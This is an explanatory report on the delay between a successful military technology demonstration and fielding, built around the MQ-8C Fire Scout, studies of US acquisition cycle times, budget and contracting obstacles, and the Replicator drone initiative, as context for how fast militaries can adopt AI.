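# Why militaries field demonstrated technologies slowly, and what that implies for AI

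## From a successful demonstration to a weapon in use

Armed forces often take years to bring a technology into regular use after a trial has shown that it works. Historians, economists and government auditors have studied this gap for decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because militaries are buying AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer unmanned vehicles. Anyone who forecasts that AI will soon change warfare is assuming something about how fast militaries can adopt it, and much of the evidence on that comes from earlier weapons. Most of the public record is American. US law requires the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) to report to Congress on its costliest programmes, and federal auditors and test officials publish much of what they find. Other countries buy and test weapons differently, so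 what causes delay in the United States may not do so elsewhere.

### Three stages

A demonstration is a trial showing that a technology can do a task at least once, under conditions its makers largely control. Fielding is the delivery of a working system to ordinary units that can operate and maintain it. The fielding delay is the time between the two. Integration comes after fielding, when a force changes how it organises, trains and fights in order to use the system.

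Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next, because each stage has different requirements. At a demonstration, the maker's own engineers choose the place and day and run the equipment, and if a part fails, the person who designed it is probably nearby. A unit in the field has a young technician, a manual and whatever spare parts the supply system has sent, and it may face an enemy who is trying to jam the radio link. Someone must also have paid for the spares and written the manual. Even then, a working system can sit in storage, or do an old job only slightly better, if nobody has changed the force's plans and habits.

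Engineers grade a technology's progress by technology readiness levels, from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 3, they have shown in the laboratory that the critical function works. At level 6, a prototype works in an environment that resembles the real one in the respects that matter, and at level 7 it works in an operational setting, such as aboard a ship. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has done its job on real missions. Demonstrations that make the news usually fall around levels 5 to 7. The steps differ in time and cost, so a technology at level 6 is not necessarily two-thirds of the way to use. The levels also don't measure whether the force receiving the technology is ready for it. A prototype can reach level 7 while the service has no trained crews for it and no money to buy it.

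### The American path

A large US weapons programme usually begins when a commander or a service reports that it cannot do something it should be able to do. Staff officers turn this need into a requirement, a document that specifies the range, payload, reliability and other performance the system must achieve. The service asks for money in its budget, and if Congress grants it, a programme office signs a development contract. The contractor builds test versions and works with government engineers to fix their faults. Typical military users then try the system under realistic combat conditions, a stage called operational testing. Production starts at a low rate and then rises. The first units receive the equipment and train on it, and eventually the force revises its doctrine, its official teaching on how to fight.

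Milestone B is the approval to begin full engineering development. It is also the formal start of most major programmes (those above a cost threshold set by Congress in law), so official schedule figures tend to leave out whatever happened earlier. A 2006 law made this approval conditional on the technology having already worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds roughly to readiness level 6. Milestone C is the approval to begin production, at first in small numbers. A weapon later reaches initial operational capability, when the first units have it and can use and maintain it. The service that buys the weapon normally declares this itself.

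The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, calls this route linear development because officials fix the requirements at the outset and then measure the programme against them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) contrasts it with the iterative practice of leading companies, which deliver a product with a first useful set of functions and improve it in cycles. The Pentagon has offered six acquisition pathways since January 2020, including a "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding within five years. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with technologies that were not yet ready. A reform strategy of November 2025 promises faster delivery, but as of July 2026 major programmes still took over 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

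### The MQ-8C Fire Scout

The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that the US Navy bought to watch the sea from small warships, went through nearly every step of the path, though not in the standard order. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, put the control system of an older and smaller Fire Scout, the MQ-8B, into the airframe of the Bell 407, a commercial helicopter. Northrop and Bell began the work in early 2010 with company money. Their demonstrator made its first fully autonomous flight that December at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona (Carey, 2012, *Northrop Grumman Gets Go-Ahead for Larger Fire Scout*).

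The request came afterwards. *U.S. Navy Wants Larger Fire Scout Airframe*, a trade report from 18 February 2011, said the Navy wanted the bigger aircraft for an urgent special operations requirement and was seeking money for the first 12 in the fiscal 2012 budget. A U.S. Navy budget document traces the requirement to an urgent needs statement from Special Operations Command, which Africa Command endorsed. The Navy therefore ran the purchase as a rapid effort outside the regular Fire Scout programme. *VTUAV December 31, 2011 SAR*, one of the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on major programmes, gives the plan as 28 aircraft and 10 ground control stations.

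Northrop's contract followed in April 2012, with a ceiling of $262 million for the first eight aircraft. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, DOT&E, noted that the Navy awarded it without competition. By March 2013 the Navy had ordered 14 aircraft and expected to deploy them in 2014, according to USNI News (2013). An MQ-8C took off from Point Mugu, California, on 31 October 2013 (the date on a Navy photograph in USNI News, 2014). This first flight came only two years and eight months after the request.

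The Navy declared initial operational capability on 28 June 2019, five years and eight months after the first flight and eight and a half years after the demonstration at Yuma. The date appears in both the Navy aviation command (NAVAIR) announcement *MQ-8C Fire Scout achieves initial operational capability* and the Department of Defense's *MQ-8 Fire Scout December 2019 SAR*.

Funding and the availability of ships account for much of the delay between demonstration and use. The Navy meant to fly the MQ-8C from the Littoral Combat Ship, a small and fast warship, but in early 2014 the Secretary of Defense capped that fleet at 32 ships instead of 52. USNI News reported that the Navy then removed all further MQ-8C purchases from its five-year plan, and that the plan to buy aircraft specifically for special operations forces was apparently dropped as well. Special operations forces, whose urgent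 need had justified the rapid purchase, would therefore have to ask the Navy to lend them a unit.

Fewer aircraft also meant a higher cost for each, since development costs much the same whether a service buys 50 or 150. The US Nunn-McCurdy law forces a formal review when unit costs rise too far above the original estimate, and the Fire Scout programme crossed the limit. In June 2014 the Pentagon certified a restructured programme for 70 aircraft of both types. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) records that the review also cancelled the Milestone C approval the Fire Scout had held since 2007. The restructuring moved the MQ-8C from its rapid track into the regular programme. Although the MQ-8C was already flying, it now needed a requirement document, which senior officers approved in November 2016, and a new Milestone C, which the programme completed on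 29 June 2017.

Meanwhile the testers lacked a ship. The Department of Defense's *MQ-8 Fire Scout December 2015 SAR* (2016) reports that trials aboard a destroyer went well in December 2014 and that an operational assessment on land followed in November 2015. In Defense Daily's *Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout IOC Delayed a Year*, the programme manager said that the aircraft had shown "very few problems in test" but that the Littoral Combat Ships were in too much demand to host it. Landing trials on one of those ships did not end until April 2017. At the end of that year, all developmental testing was complete and the programme was waiting for a ship on which to begin operational testing, according to the Department of Defense's *MQ-8 Fire Scout December 2017 SAR* (2018).

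The flying hours fit this account. The MQ-8C logged about 750 hours of developmental testing in its first 26 months and only about 350 in the next 24. A programme busy finding and fixing faults in the air would probably have flown more.

The Navy's forecasts slid along with events. The entry for March 2014 comes from the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014).

| When the forecast was current | What the Navy expected | Source |
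|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Deployment in 2014 | USNI News |
| March 2014 | Initial operational capability in July–September 2015 | U.S. Navy |
| February 2015 | The same in July–September 2016 | U.S. Navy |
| December 2017 | The same in December 2018 | Department of Defense |
| Outcome | 28 June 2019 | Department of Defense |

Operational testing finally ran from April 2018 to March 2019, with 35 flights from an airfield in Maryland and from a Littoral Combat Ship off California. The aircraft stayed up much longer than the MQ-8B and never lost its control link, but the Navy's testers and DOT&E both judged the system not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not able to survive cyberattack. The aircraft broke down too often, its camera gave poor images, and the video data link was unreliable. Operators had too much to do, and the system for supplying parts was not yet fully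 developed. The Navy declared initial operational capability three months after the tests ended, and DOT&E sent its report to Congress in September.

Later events make it hard to treat 2019 as the start of the MQ-8C's real use. The Navy sent it on an operational deployment on 14 December 2021, two and a half years after clearing it for operations (ASDNews, *NGC-Built MQ-8C Fire Scout Makes Operational Deployment with the US Navy*, 2022). By January 2023 the Navy was operating 10 of the 38 aircraft it had bought and had put the rest in storage (Burgess, *Navy Is Sustaining 10 Operational MQ-8C Fire Scout UAVs; Rest in Storage*, 2023). A version with a new radar also did not satisfy the testers. The Navy began to dispose of the whole fleet in fiscal 2024 and planned to finish in fiscal 2026 (DOT&E, *MQ-8C Fire Scout*).

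Etemadi and Kamp (2021), in *Fire Scout*, count almost 20 years from the start of the whole programme to the MQ-8C's operational capability, including a cancellation in 2002 and a restart in 2003. Yet before the Navy declared the older MQ-8B operational in March 2014, crews had been flying it on anti-piracy and counter-drug missions since 2009, and others had flown it in Afghanistan. The MQ-8C, by contrast, reached initial operational capability before its first real missions, so that milestone is a rough marker of fielding.

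### Waste, or unfinished work

Some people see a history like this as waste that better management could remove. The MQ-8C used a commercial airframe and a control system that had already flown for years, and much of the time after 2013 went on a cost review, new approvals and a queue for ships. If the Navy had given the programme a ship in 2015, as planned, the programme might have reached the same point two or three years sooner.

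Others point to the work that a demonstration leaves undone. The flight at Yuma in 2010 showed that the old control system could fly the new airframe. It could not show whether the helicopter would land itself on a rolling deck. That question was still partly open in 2017, because the requirement called for landings with the ship rolling up to 5 degrees either way, and the weather during the trials let the testers confirm only 4. The camera, the data link, the operators' workload and the stock of spares also had to be tested by ordinary crews at sea, and several of them caused problems there. Putting the helicopter on a ship earlier would probably have revealed the same faults sooner, but it would not have fixed them.

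The Fire Scout partly supports both views but also poses problems for each. Without the waits, the Navy would have sooner received an aircraft that failed its tests. But the remaining work was not finished during the long delay, and the Navy declared the aircraft ready with its main faults unfixed. A long programme is therefore poor evidence that anyone is using the time to make the system reliable.

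The same disagreement runs through the debate on military AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) sorts the obstacles into eight classes, from technical limits and bureaucratic process to testing and oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants many of them reduced, but argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than abolish them, partly because soldiers will use AI systems only as far as they trust them. An official who regards most of the delay as waste would remove more of the testing and oversight.

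If most of the delay between demonstration and fielding is waste, then forces that skip steps, whether because of war or reform, should field equipment much faster, and it should work about as well. If most of the delay is spent on work the demonstration left unfinished, then hurried equipment should fail more often when ordinary units use it, or soldiers and engineers should end up doing that work at the front.

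## How long fielding takes, and what the figures measure

Published averages for how long large American weapons programmes take range from about five years to more than twelve. GAO's average, published in July 2026, was over 12 years. *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability* (Antón 2026), published two months earlier, put the average at 5.1 years for programmes started since 2010. Both averages are based on official schedule data for major programmes. They differ mainly because they cover different programmes and, to a lesser extent, because they measure from different starting points.

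### Where the clock starts and stops

GAO measures the time from programme start to initial operational capability. According to its methods appendix, programme start usually means Milestone B, but a few programmes have an earlier official start, around Milestone A, when engineers begin maturing the technology. For programmes that entered through the middle tier, GAO counts from the start of that effort.

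GAO reviewed 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. GAO used planned dates for another 17 that had not yet reached it, and their average was 149 months, or 12.4 years. The other 15 had no date or a classified one. The average for the 60 programmes with available dates is about 11.4 years, so the headline figure of just over 12 years is closer to the average for the 17 unfinished programmes than to the average for all 60.

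Antón, the chief scientist of a Pentagon-sponsored research centre on acquisition, included only programmes that had reached initial operational capability by April 2025. The 128 programmes in his sample had passed Milestone B or C between June 1979 and May 2023, and they took 7.6 years on average. A quarter took less than five years, and another quarter took more than about ten. He then compared programmes started before and after January 2010, a dividing line he calls somewhat arbitrary. Those that began at Milestone B averaged 8.7 years if they started before then (93 programmes) and 5.6 years if they started later (18 programmes). The other 17 programmes skipped Milestone B and began at Milestone C because their technology was already fairly mature. They took about 3.5 years, with no significant change over time.

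Two earlier studies found no general trend in cycle times. One of them, *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016), plotted about 100 programmes and parts of programmes by the year in which they reached initial operational capability. The median cycle time stayed near eight years from the late 1980s onwards for aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and satellites alike. Cycle times rose only among the programmes with the highest procurement costs. Tate suggests that these highly visible cases may have persuaded people that everything was slowing down.

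*Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) goes further back, covering more than 200 programmes started since the early 1960s. They took 6.9 years on average, with a median of 6.6. Among completed programmes, the time taken was not significantly related to the starting year. Where possible, Dwyer counted later versions of a weapon separately. These tend to arrive faster than the original, which probably explains part of the difference from GAO.

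| Study | Programmes counted | Usual start of the clock | Unfinished programmes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 60 current programmes with usable dates | Milestone B | Included at their planned dates | Mean of 11 years if finished, 12.4 if not |
| Antón | 128 | Milestone B or C | Left out | Mean of 8.1 years before 2010, 5.1 since |
| Tate | About 100 | Milestone B | Left out | Median near 8 years, no trend |
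| Dwyer | Over 200 | Milestone B or C | Included if started before fiscal 2015 | Mean of 6.9 years, median of 6.6 |

The Hudson Institute's *Competing in Time*, by Dan Patt and Bill Greenwalt, gives the most pessimistic history. It measures the time from the origin of a new concept for a military capability to the capability's first fielding. By that measure, ships and aircraft commonly took around five years before the Pentagon adopted its present planning and budgeting processes in the 1960s. The time has grown steadily since, and newly started weapon systems now take more than ten years.

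New aircraft took five years on average between 1945 and 1974, according to Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist. The time then rose by about five years per decade, to 11 years for the F-18, 16 for the B-2 and 20 for the F-22. Her figures are a version of those that Acquisition Talk's *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development?* traces to a report.

These numbers don't contradict Tate's flat median. Tate also found an increase among the costliest programmes, which include new combat aircraft, and a list of new designs leaves out the upgrades that lower the general average. Coleman's explanation for the increase is weaker. She linked it to a set of acquisition rules from 1975, but Acquisition Talk points out that most of those rules were already in force in the 1960s, and that the F-16 and several other quick aircraft came from outside the formal process.

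Another problem with the early figures is that the F-111's official date, like the MQ-8C's, came before the aircraft was ready for regular use. The F-111 reached initial operational capability in 1967, after about six years, but needed several more years of repairs before it was fully operational. Some newer programmes have the same problem. The Air Force declared its KC-46A tanker operational in October 2024, but the programme has yet to meet a separate milestone for having the required assets available.

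### Programmes that have not finished

A study that counts only completed programmes can underestimate how long fielding takes. If five programmes start in 2015 and take 4, 6, 8, 12 and 15 years, their average is 9 years. An analyst who counts only those completed by 2025 will miss the last two, which finish in 2027 and 2030, and will calculate an average of 6 years.

The error is larger for programmes that started more recently. If five more programmes with the same durations started in 2020, the analyst would see only the one that took 4 years. The average time would seem to fall from 6 years to 4.

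Looking only at programmes still under way produces the opposite error. Suppose that an identical batch of five starts every year. At any time, fifteen of the 15-year programmes will be in progress but only four of the 4-year ones, because slow programmes stay on the list longer. The 45 programmes in progress will eventually average 10.8 years, well above the true average of 9. GAO's 17 unfinished programmes are a sample of this kind, so their average is probably higher than the average for all programmes.

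But GAO's reliance on planned dates lowers its average, since plans tend to be too early. Dwyer found that programmes took on average 31 percent longer than first estimated, with a median of 15 percent. Tate measured each programme's optimism by comparing its first estimate with the average for weapons of its type. A programme that planned on six years when the average was eight would be 25 percent optimistic. The more optimistic the estimate, the more the schedule slipped, and on average the percentage slip was larger than the percentage of optimism.

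Current schedules also look optimistic. GAO found that two programmes had officially postponed initial operational capability by more than a year since its previous review, and eight others had delayed the tests or production decisions that precede it. The Navy has moved the date for its Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine by six months, although the programme estimates that the first boat will arrive at least 18 months after its contracted delivery date. The published averages don't show whether these optimistic dates outweigh the surplus of slow programmes.

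Tate's method, which groups programmes by finishing date, partly avoids both errors. If the same batch of five starts every year, one programme of each length also finishes every year, so the method gives the correct average of 9. The method fails when the number of new starts rises or falls sharply. It also shows changes late, because a typical programme that finished in 2015 had begun around 2007.

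An analyst could also count the unfinished programmes without guessing when they will end. In the first example, three of the five programmes have finished by 2025 and the other two have already run for 10 years, so the median for all five is 8 years. Medical researchers use the same reasoning, called survival analysis, when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

### Whether programmes have become faster since 2010

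A programme that started in January 2010 had 15 years to appear in Antón's data, but one that started in January 2020 could appear only if it took less than five and a half years. Programmes that started before 2010 had at least 15 years, which is enough for nearly any programme to finish. None of his 18 recent Milestone B programmes took longer than 9.5 years, whereas a quarter of the 93 earlier ones took more than 10.9.

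Antón's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. The estimate assumes that programmes since 2010 take as long as the earlier ones, with the same average and quartiles, and that they started at an even rate until May 2023. Those finished by April 2025 would then average about six and a half years, because the slower ones would still be running. About two-thirds of the apparent fall from 8.7 to 5.6 years could therefore come from the cut-off date. The effect would be smaller if most of the 18 programmes started soon after 2010, but Antón does not list their start dates.

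The mix of weapon types also changed. Aircraft, which are slow to field, make up a smaller share of the recent group, and the earlier group includes eight space programmes while the recent one has none. If each type had kept its old average, the change in mix would have lowered the overall figure from 8.7 to 8.2 years. After both corrections, the remaining improvement is probably less than a year, and with 18 programmes a difference of that size could be chance.

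Antón found that the difference between the two groups of Milestone B programmes was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0008. The test compares only completed programmes, so it cannot detect slow ones that are missing from one group. He warns that the groups are small and that the newer weapons may be less complex, and he suggests studying whether programmes gave up performance or cybersecurity for speed. None of these cautions concerns the missing programmes, which seem to be the larger problem.

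One of the missing programmes is OCX, the new ground control system for GPS satellites. It began after 2010 and by late 2025 had spent more than 13 years in development, longer than any of the 18 programmes in Antón's recent group. He could not count it because it had never reached initial operational capability.

Dwyer treated unfinished programmes more carefully. The main analysis excluded active programmes that started after fiscal 2014, because young programmes have optimistic plans and have had little time to fall behind them, a problem Dwyer calls maturity bias. The older active programmes had a significantly longer median time than the completed ones. Dwyer suggests that the Pentagon may have more programmes that are extremely slow than it used to. But slow programmes are more likely to still be active, so the same difference would appear even if nothing had changed. The flat trend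 among completed programmes is also inconclusive, because if recent programmes had become slower, many of the slow ones would not be complete yet.

A reasonable estimate for a typical major programme is seven to nine years from the official start to initial operational capability, though some programmes take well over ten. The evidence does not establish that the typical programme has become much faster since 2010 or much slower since the 1980s. There is better evidence that the most expensive weapons have come to take longer, because Tate found this increase without relying on recent starting dates and the record of new aircraft is consistent with it.

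### Programmes that end in cancellation

An analyst who waits long enough can count every programme that finishes, but not those that officials cancel. If the Pentagon had cancelled the 15-year programme in the example during its eleventh year, the final average would be 7.5 years instead of 9. A department could therefore lower its average by cancelling slow programmes, without any unit receiving its equipment earlier.

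This is a large omission in the American data. Tate cites a 2011 review of Army acquisition, led by Gilbert Decker and Louis Wagner, which found that only about a quarter of the Army's spending on development and testing between 1995 and 2009 went to programmes that delivered anything to the field. Cancellations have continued. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development. In November 2025 the Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate from 20 ships to two, after more than five years. OCX may never enter the statistics either. After more than $7 billion of spending, the Air Force's acquisition chief has recommended cancelling it.

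How to count cancelled programmes depends on what one wants to know. Tate argues that the history of a technically impossible or unaffordable programme is little guide to how long a feasible one takes. He found few, if any, major programmes since 2000 that officials had cancelled only because the weapon would arrive too late to be useful. It is therefore reasonable to leave out the failures when planning the schedule of a sound design.

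When a programme fails to deliver, troops have to wait for the next one. The Marine Corps began trying to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier in 1995. It went through two programmes and started a third, and in 2016 it did not expect to field one before 2025. The Army began trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter in 1985, with the Comanche programme, and was still looking for a replacement three decades later. If one of these successors is eventually fielded, a measurement that starts at its own Milestone B will leave out most of the wait.

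Cancellations may also help explain why Tate's median stayed flat while weapons became far more complex. He suggests that engineers' abilities roughly kept pace with the designs, but adds this is partly true by definition. The Pentagon cancelled the designs that went too far beyond the state of the art, so they never affected the median.

### The years before the official start

None of these studies measures from a demonstration. US law requires a successful demonstration before Milestone B, the official start, so part of the fielding delay should normally come before that point. Patt and Greenwalt measure from the origin of a concept, which is earlier but hard to date, and may come long before anyone has built anything.

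The development time of the F-18 fighter ranges from five to about 11 years, depending on where the count starts. Acquisition Talk's *How to rejuvenate speed in the aerospace and defense sector* (2022) criticises a table that gives five years, counted from the aircraft's first flight in 1978 to its entry into service in 1983. Counting from the start of the programme in 1975 gives eight years. The design came from the YF-17, a 1972 prototype, and including those three earlier years gives about 11.

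It is less clear whether those three years count as fielding delay. Northrop designed the YF-17 for the Air Force and had never made an aircraft for the Navy. McDonnell Douglas took over as lead contractor. By Acquisition Talk's account, it basically built a new aircraft that had to look like the old one for political reasons. If the YF-17 did not demonstrate the F-18, the first real demonstration came in 1978, and the official eight years overstate the delay by three. So although official figures usually leave out time after a technology is first demonstrated, they can also include time before the first demonstration of the complete weapon.

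The MQ-8C Fire Scout was fielded eight and a half years after the demonstration at Yuma but only two years after its new Milestone C, so measuring from the milestone would miss most of the delay.

The earlier period can also consist mostly of deliberation. Greenwalt (2021) estimates in *Competing in Time*, an opinion article about the Hudson Institute report, that the Pentagon now needs seven years of decisions before work on a new programme can start. Something really new may then take another 21 years to reach initial operational capability, as the F-35 fighter did. Greenwalt was arguing for a radical overhaul of the system and chose an extreme case. The seven years is a general estimate of decision time, some of which may pass before anyone has demonstrated the technology.

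The Decker–Wagner review says the Army should expect to take 6 to 11 years to reach Milestone C with a new system that uses only proven technology, and 8 to 14 years with a revolutionary one, even if managers do everything right. It counts from the formal decision to look for new equipment, which comes well before Milestone B. The first units would receive their equipment some time after Milestone C. These figures are the reviewers' expectations, not measured averages, but they suggest that a decade between recognising a need and fielding a new weapon does not by itself show that the programme was badly managed.

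### Beyond large American programmes

Comparable records from other countries are scarce. Dwyer roughly compared China with the United States, using press reports of when Chinese development began or officials issued contracts. The J-20 fighter seems to have taken about 15 years and the Y-20 transport aircraft about 10, against an American average of 6.6 years for aircraft. China's Type 093 submarine and Type 052 destroyer took about 10 years each, and its carrier *Shandong* about five, against an American average of 7.5 for ships and submarines. China's apparent slowness may partly come from measuring different periods, since nobody knows how closely the dates in press reports correspond to American milestones.

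Dwyer also compared the Pentagon with private industry. Development times for commercial aircraft rose from about four years to seven after 1965, while those for commercial vehicles fell from about seven years to two. The American military's averages were similar to industry's, but its slowest programmes took far longer. This suggests that long development times are not unique to the Pentagon, at least for aircraft, although airliners and stealth fighters pose very different engineering problems.

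The studies cover only programmes above a cost threshold, so all of these averages exclude small purchases and most software that a service buys on its own. Antón notes that the Pentagon's software pathway aims to deliver a first usable version within a year, and that most of its projects are smaller and simpler than a major programme. The seven to nine years that a typical major programme takes may be a fair guide for AI that arrives as part of a new aircraft or ship, but it is a poor one for an AI program that runs on computers a unit already has.

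## Requirements, budgets and contracts

To buy a proven technology in quantity, a US service needs an approved requirement, money that Congress has granted for that purpose, and a contract. Different people control each of these, on different schedules, so a technology can wait for years even if it works and nobody opposes it. The rules described here are American, and other countries divide power over military spending differently.

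### Requirements fixed in advance

The need for new equipment has usually been confirmed first by the regional command that wants it, then by the Joint Staff in Washington, and then by the service that will pay for it. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of the Replicator drone initiative, estimates that validating a need and choosing equipment to meet it can take one to two years in all. Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator as deputy secretary of defense, wrote the history with Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. In their experience, no official could approve a programme alone, though many could block one.

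A requirement's contents can delay a programme more than its approval does, because officials set the targets before engineers know what is achievable. If one target proves too hard to reach, the engineers keep working on it, even where users would have accepted less. If something better comes on the market, the programme may still build what the requirement describes. GAO warns that weapons developed this way risk being obsolete when they arrive.

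Regular contact with users could correct a bad requirement early. GAO reported in 2019 that the programme for OCX, the GPS control system, was not incorporating users' comments and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. The Space Force terminated OCX in April 2026. Of 48 programmes that GAO reviewed that year, 45 collected users' comments or planned to, but only 13 had or planned a formal agreement to keep users involved throughout development.

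### Money requested two years ahead

Planning, requesting and granting money normally takes about two years. Officials first fit each purchase into a five-year plan. The president usually sends the annual budget request to Congress in late winter or spring, and if Congress acts on time, the money becomes available when the fiscal year begins in October. A service that wants to start buying a drone in October 2027 therefore has to start making its case around the end of 2025.

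Congress often passes the defence budget late. Between 2011 and 2023, the Pentagon spent a total of nearly five years under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that largely freeze each budget line at its previous level. A freeze hurts new purchases most, because they had no budget line the year before. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defence budget in March 2024, almost six months into the fiscal year. For fiscal 2025 it passed no regular defence budget, and the Pentagon spent the whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time.

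Officials can move money between purposes during the year, a procedure called reprogramming. Above a certain amount they need the consent of four congressional committees, and they must first find a programme that has more money than it can use. Congress also divides money into categories, so a service cannot simply spend research funds on production. It has made a partial exception for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms. Some of DIU's money is "colorless", meaning it can pay for research, purchases or maintenance.

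The two-year cycle fits AI especially badly, since the software changes much faster than the budget. A request that names a particular product may be out of date before the money arrives, while a request for a general sum would require Congress to approve spending that nobody can yet describe. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, ran into this problem when he sought funds for it. He told Steckler that he left a meeting with House appropriators feeling he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". He wanted room to experiment, but they demanded a line-by-line account.

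### The gap after the prototype

The delay between a successful prototype and the first money to buy it in quantity is often called the valley of death. Suppose a small company's drone passes its trials in January 2026, and its research contract then ends. The budget request for the fiscal year beginning in October 2026 is nearly finished, so the company's first regular chance to get production money is in October 2027. Until then, it must pay its engineers for 21 months from other income or investors. The service could have asked for production money before the trials, but it would then have been asking Congress to buy something that might not work.

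A Pentagon study that Hicks commissioned in 2021 found several such gaps. Projects stalled between basic research and advanced development, between the prototype and an established programme, and between a small programme and production on a useful scale. Hicks and Sherman accept that the gaps are useful when they filter out weaker ideas, but object that good products also stall there and that established contractors have an unfair advantage in getting through.

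Lack of money only partly explains slow fielding. One Pentagon program under Hicks paid for field trials of promising equipment and helped get successful projects into the services' budgets. Of its first 23 projects, nine proved mature enough to hand over to the services. The other 14 would presumably have needed more engineering even if production money had been available.

### Spending early and stopping late

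While some finished prototypes wait for money, other programmes get large sums too soon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) traces this to how officials secure and keep their budgets. They must obtain long-range funding before anyone fully understands whether a programme makes sense. They then hurry to sign large contracts, because any unspent money may go to another programme. This gives managers a reason to sign the production contract on schedule, which looks like success until the equipment arrives, rather than admit that a design needs another year of work and risk losing the money.

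Military promotions can reinforce the habit. Steckler argues that they reward officers more for avoiding failure than for unexpected success, which makes it hard for commanders to accept the failures that experiments bring. The Pentagon also tended to add rules after each cost overrun or failed programme, until its staff learned to put compliance first.

Old equipment competes with new equipment for money. When a new aircraft or ship is late, the service pays to keep its predecessor running, which leaves less to fix the problems that caused the delay. The money spent on old equipment can also be wasted, as when the Navy spent $1.84 billion modernising four cruisers and then retired them before they deployed again.

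Members of Congress often protect existing programmes, sometimes against the wishes of the service that owns them. According to Steckler, Democrats and Republicans lobbied for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, despite its technical faults and cost overruns, because thousands of manufacturing jobs depended on it. The MQ-8C Fire Scout had to wait for this ship.

The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, is a less clear case. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire it and spend the money on a drone that can cope better with jamming. The House and Senate appropriations committees have repeatedly refused because the Air Force's plans for a replacement did not satisfy them. Their caution is reasonable when new weapons so often arrive late or never. But keeping the old drone flying uses up money needed for its successor.

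### The rapid path and the IVAS headset

The Pentagon's five-year middle-tier pathway was meant to shorten this process, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it by 2025 began with immature technology. GAO counts technology as immature at readiness level 6 or lower, though satellites may pass at 6. The law is less strict for major programmes, which may start at about level 6. The middle-tier programmes GAO reviewed generally fell short of that standard too, starting around level 5 or lower, with a few at level 3 or 4.

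Another 11 programmes started without identifying which of their technologies were critical. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle programme identified them only in its seventh year, and several turned out to be immature. The plan to give the B-52 bomber new engines has moved from the middle tier to the ordinary path, and the Air Force now expects an initial capability 14 years after the effort began. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. It was an easier project because it is a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades.

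Pentagon policy helps explain why so many programmes start too early. It calls for middle-tier technology to be mature enough to field within five years, but sets no minimum readiness level. GAO also found that the services had no other good way to finish developing technologies they considered important. Some programmes are probably on the rapid path because it funds work that would otherwise fall into the valley of death.

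The Army used this path for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset meant to overlay information on soldiers' view of the battlefield. Since 2018 the programme has gone through three acquisition efforts and three versions of the headset, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. The Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions. Because these did not meet soldiers' needs, the Army is putting them into storage, except for some it may use for testing. According to GAO, IVAS has yet to deliver any operational capability, and the Army plans to start again with a new rapid prototyping programme.

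The Army therefore had thousands of headsets before it had a design that soldiers could use. Faster contracts allowed production to start earlier but did not solve the design's problems.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Hicks announced that within 18 to 24 months the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat. She wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years but had not yet chosen the systems. Hicks's team had kept the announcement secret from most of the Pentagon so that nobody could weaken the plan beforehand.

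Replicator tested how fast the Pentagon could move under the existing rules. Senate appropriators had just refused to let it start programmes freely between budgets. Hicks therefore used money already in the services' accounts, supplemented by reprogramming, and left the services in charge of buying. Bill Greenwalt, the acquisition analyst, warned a House hearing that October that the Pentagon could rarely meet such a timetable, and then only outside the normal budgeting rules (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative*, 2026).

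The early steps went quickly. Officials from the regional command, the Joint Staff and the services confirmed requirements together on secure calls instead of passing memos from office to office. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement. The group included the Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. The first deliveries came in May 2024.

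Replicator's funding moved more slowly. In February 2024 the Pentagon asked to move $300 million into the programme. Congress instead included the money in the overdue 2024 budget, which it passed that March. The Pentagon requested another $500 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress passed no regular defence budget for that year. A separate spending law of July 2025 contained a $500 million item that, according to Hicks and Sherman, appeared to match the request. If this was Replicator's second instalment, it arrived nine months into the fiscal year and weeks before the programme's deadline.

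By August 2025 the Pentagon had apparently delivered hundreds of systems, although the exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator at DIU, is the best-known source for the figure. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes him as saying that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by the time he left early that summer. Thousands more were on contract and still in production. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Allen thought the goal was on track when he left.

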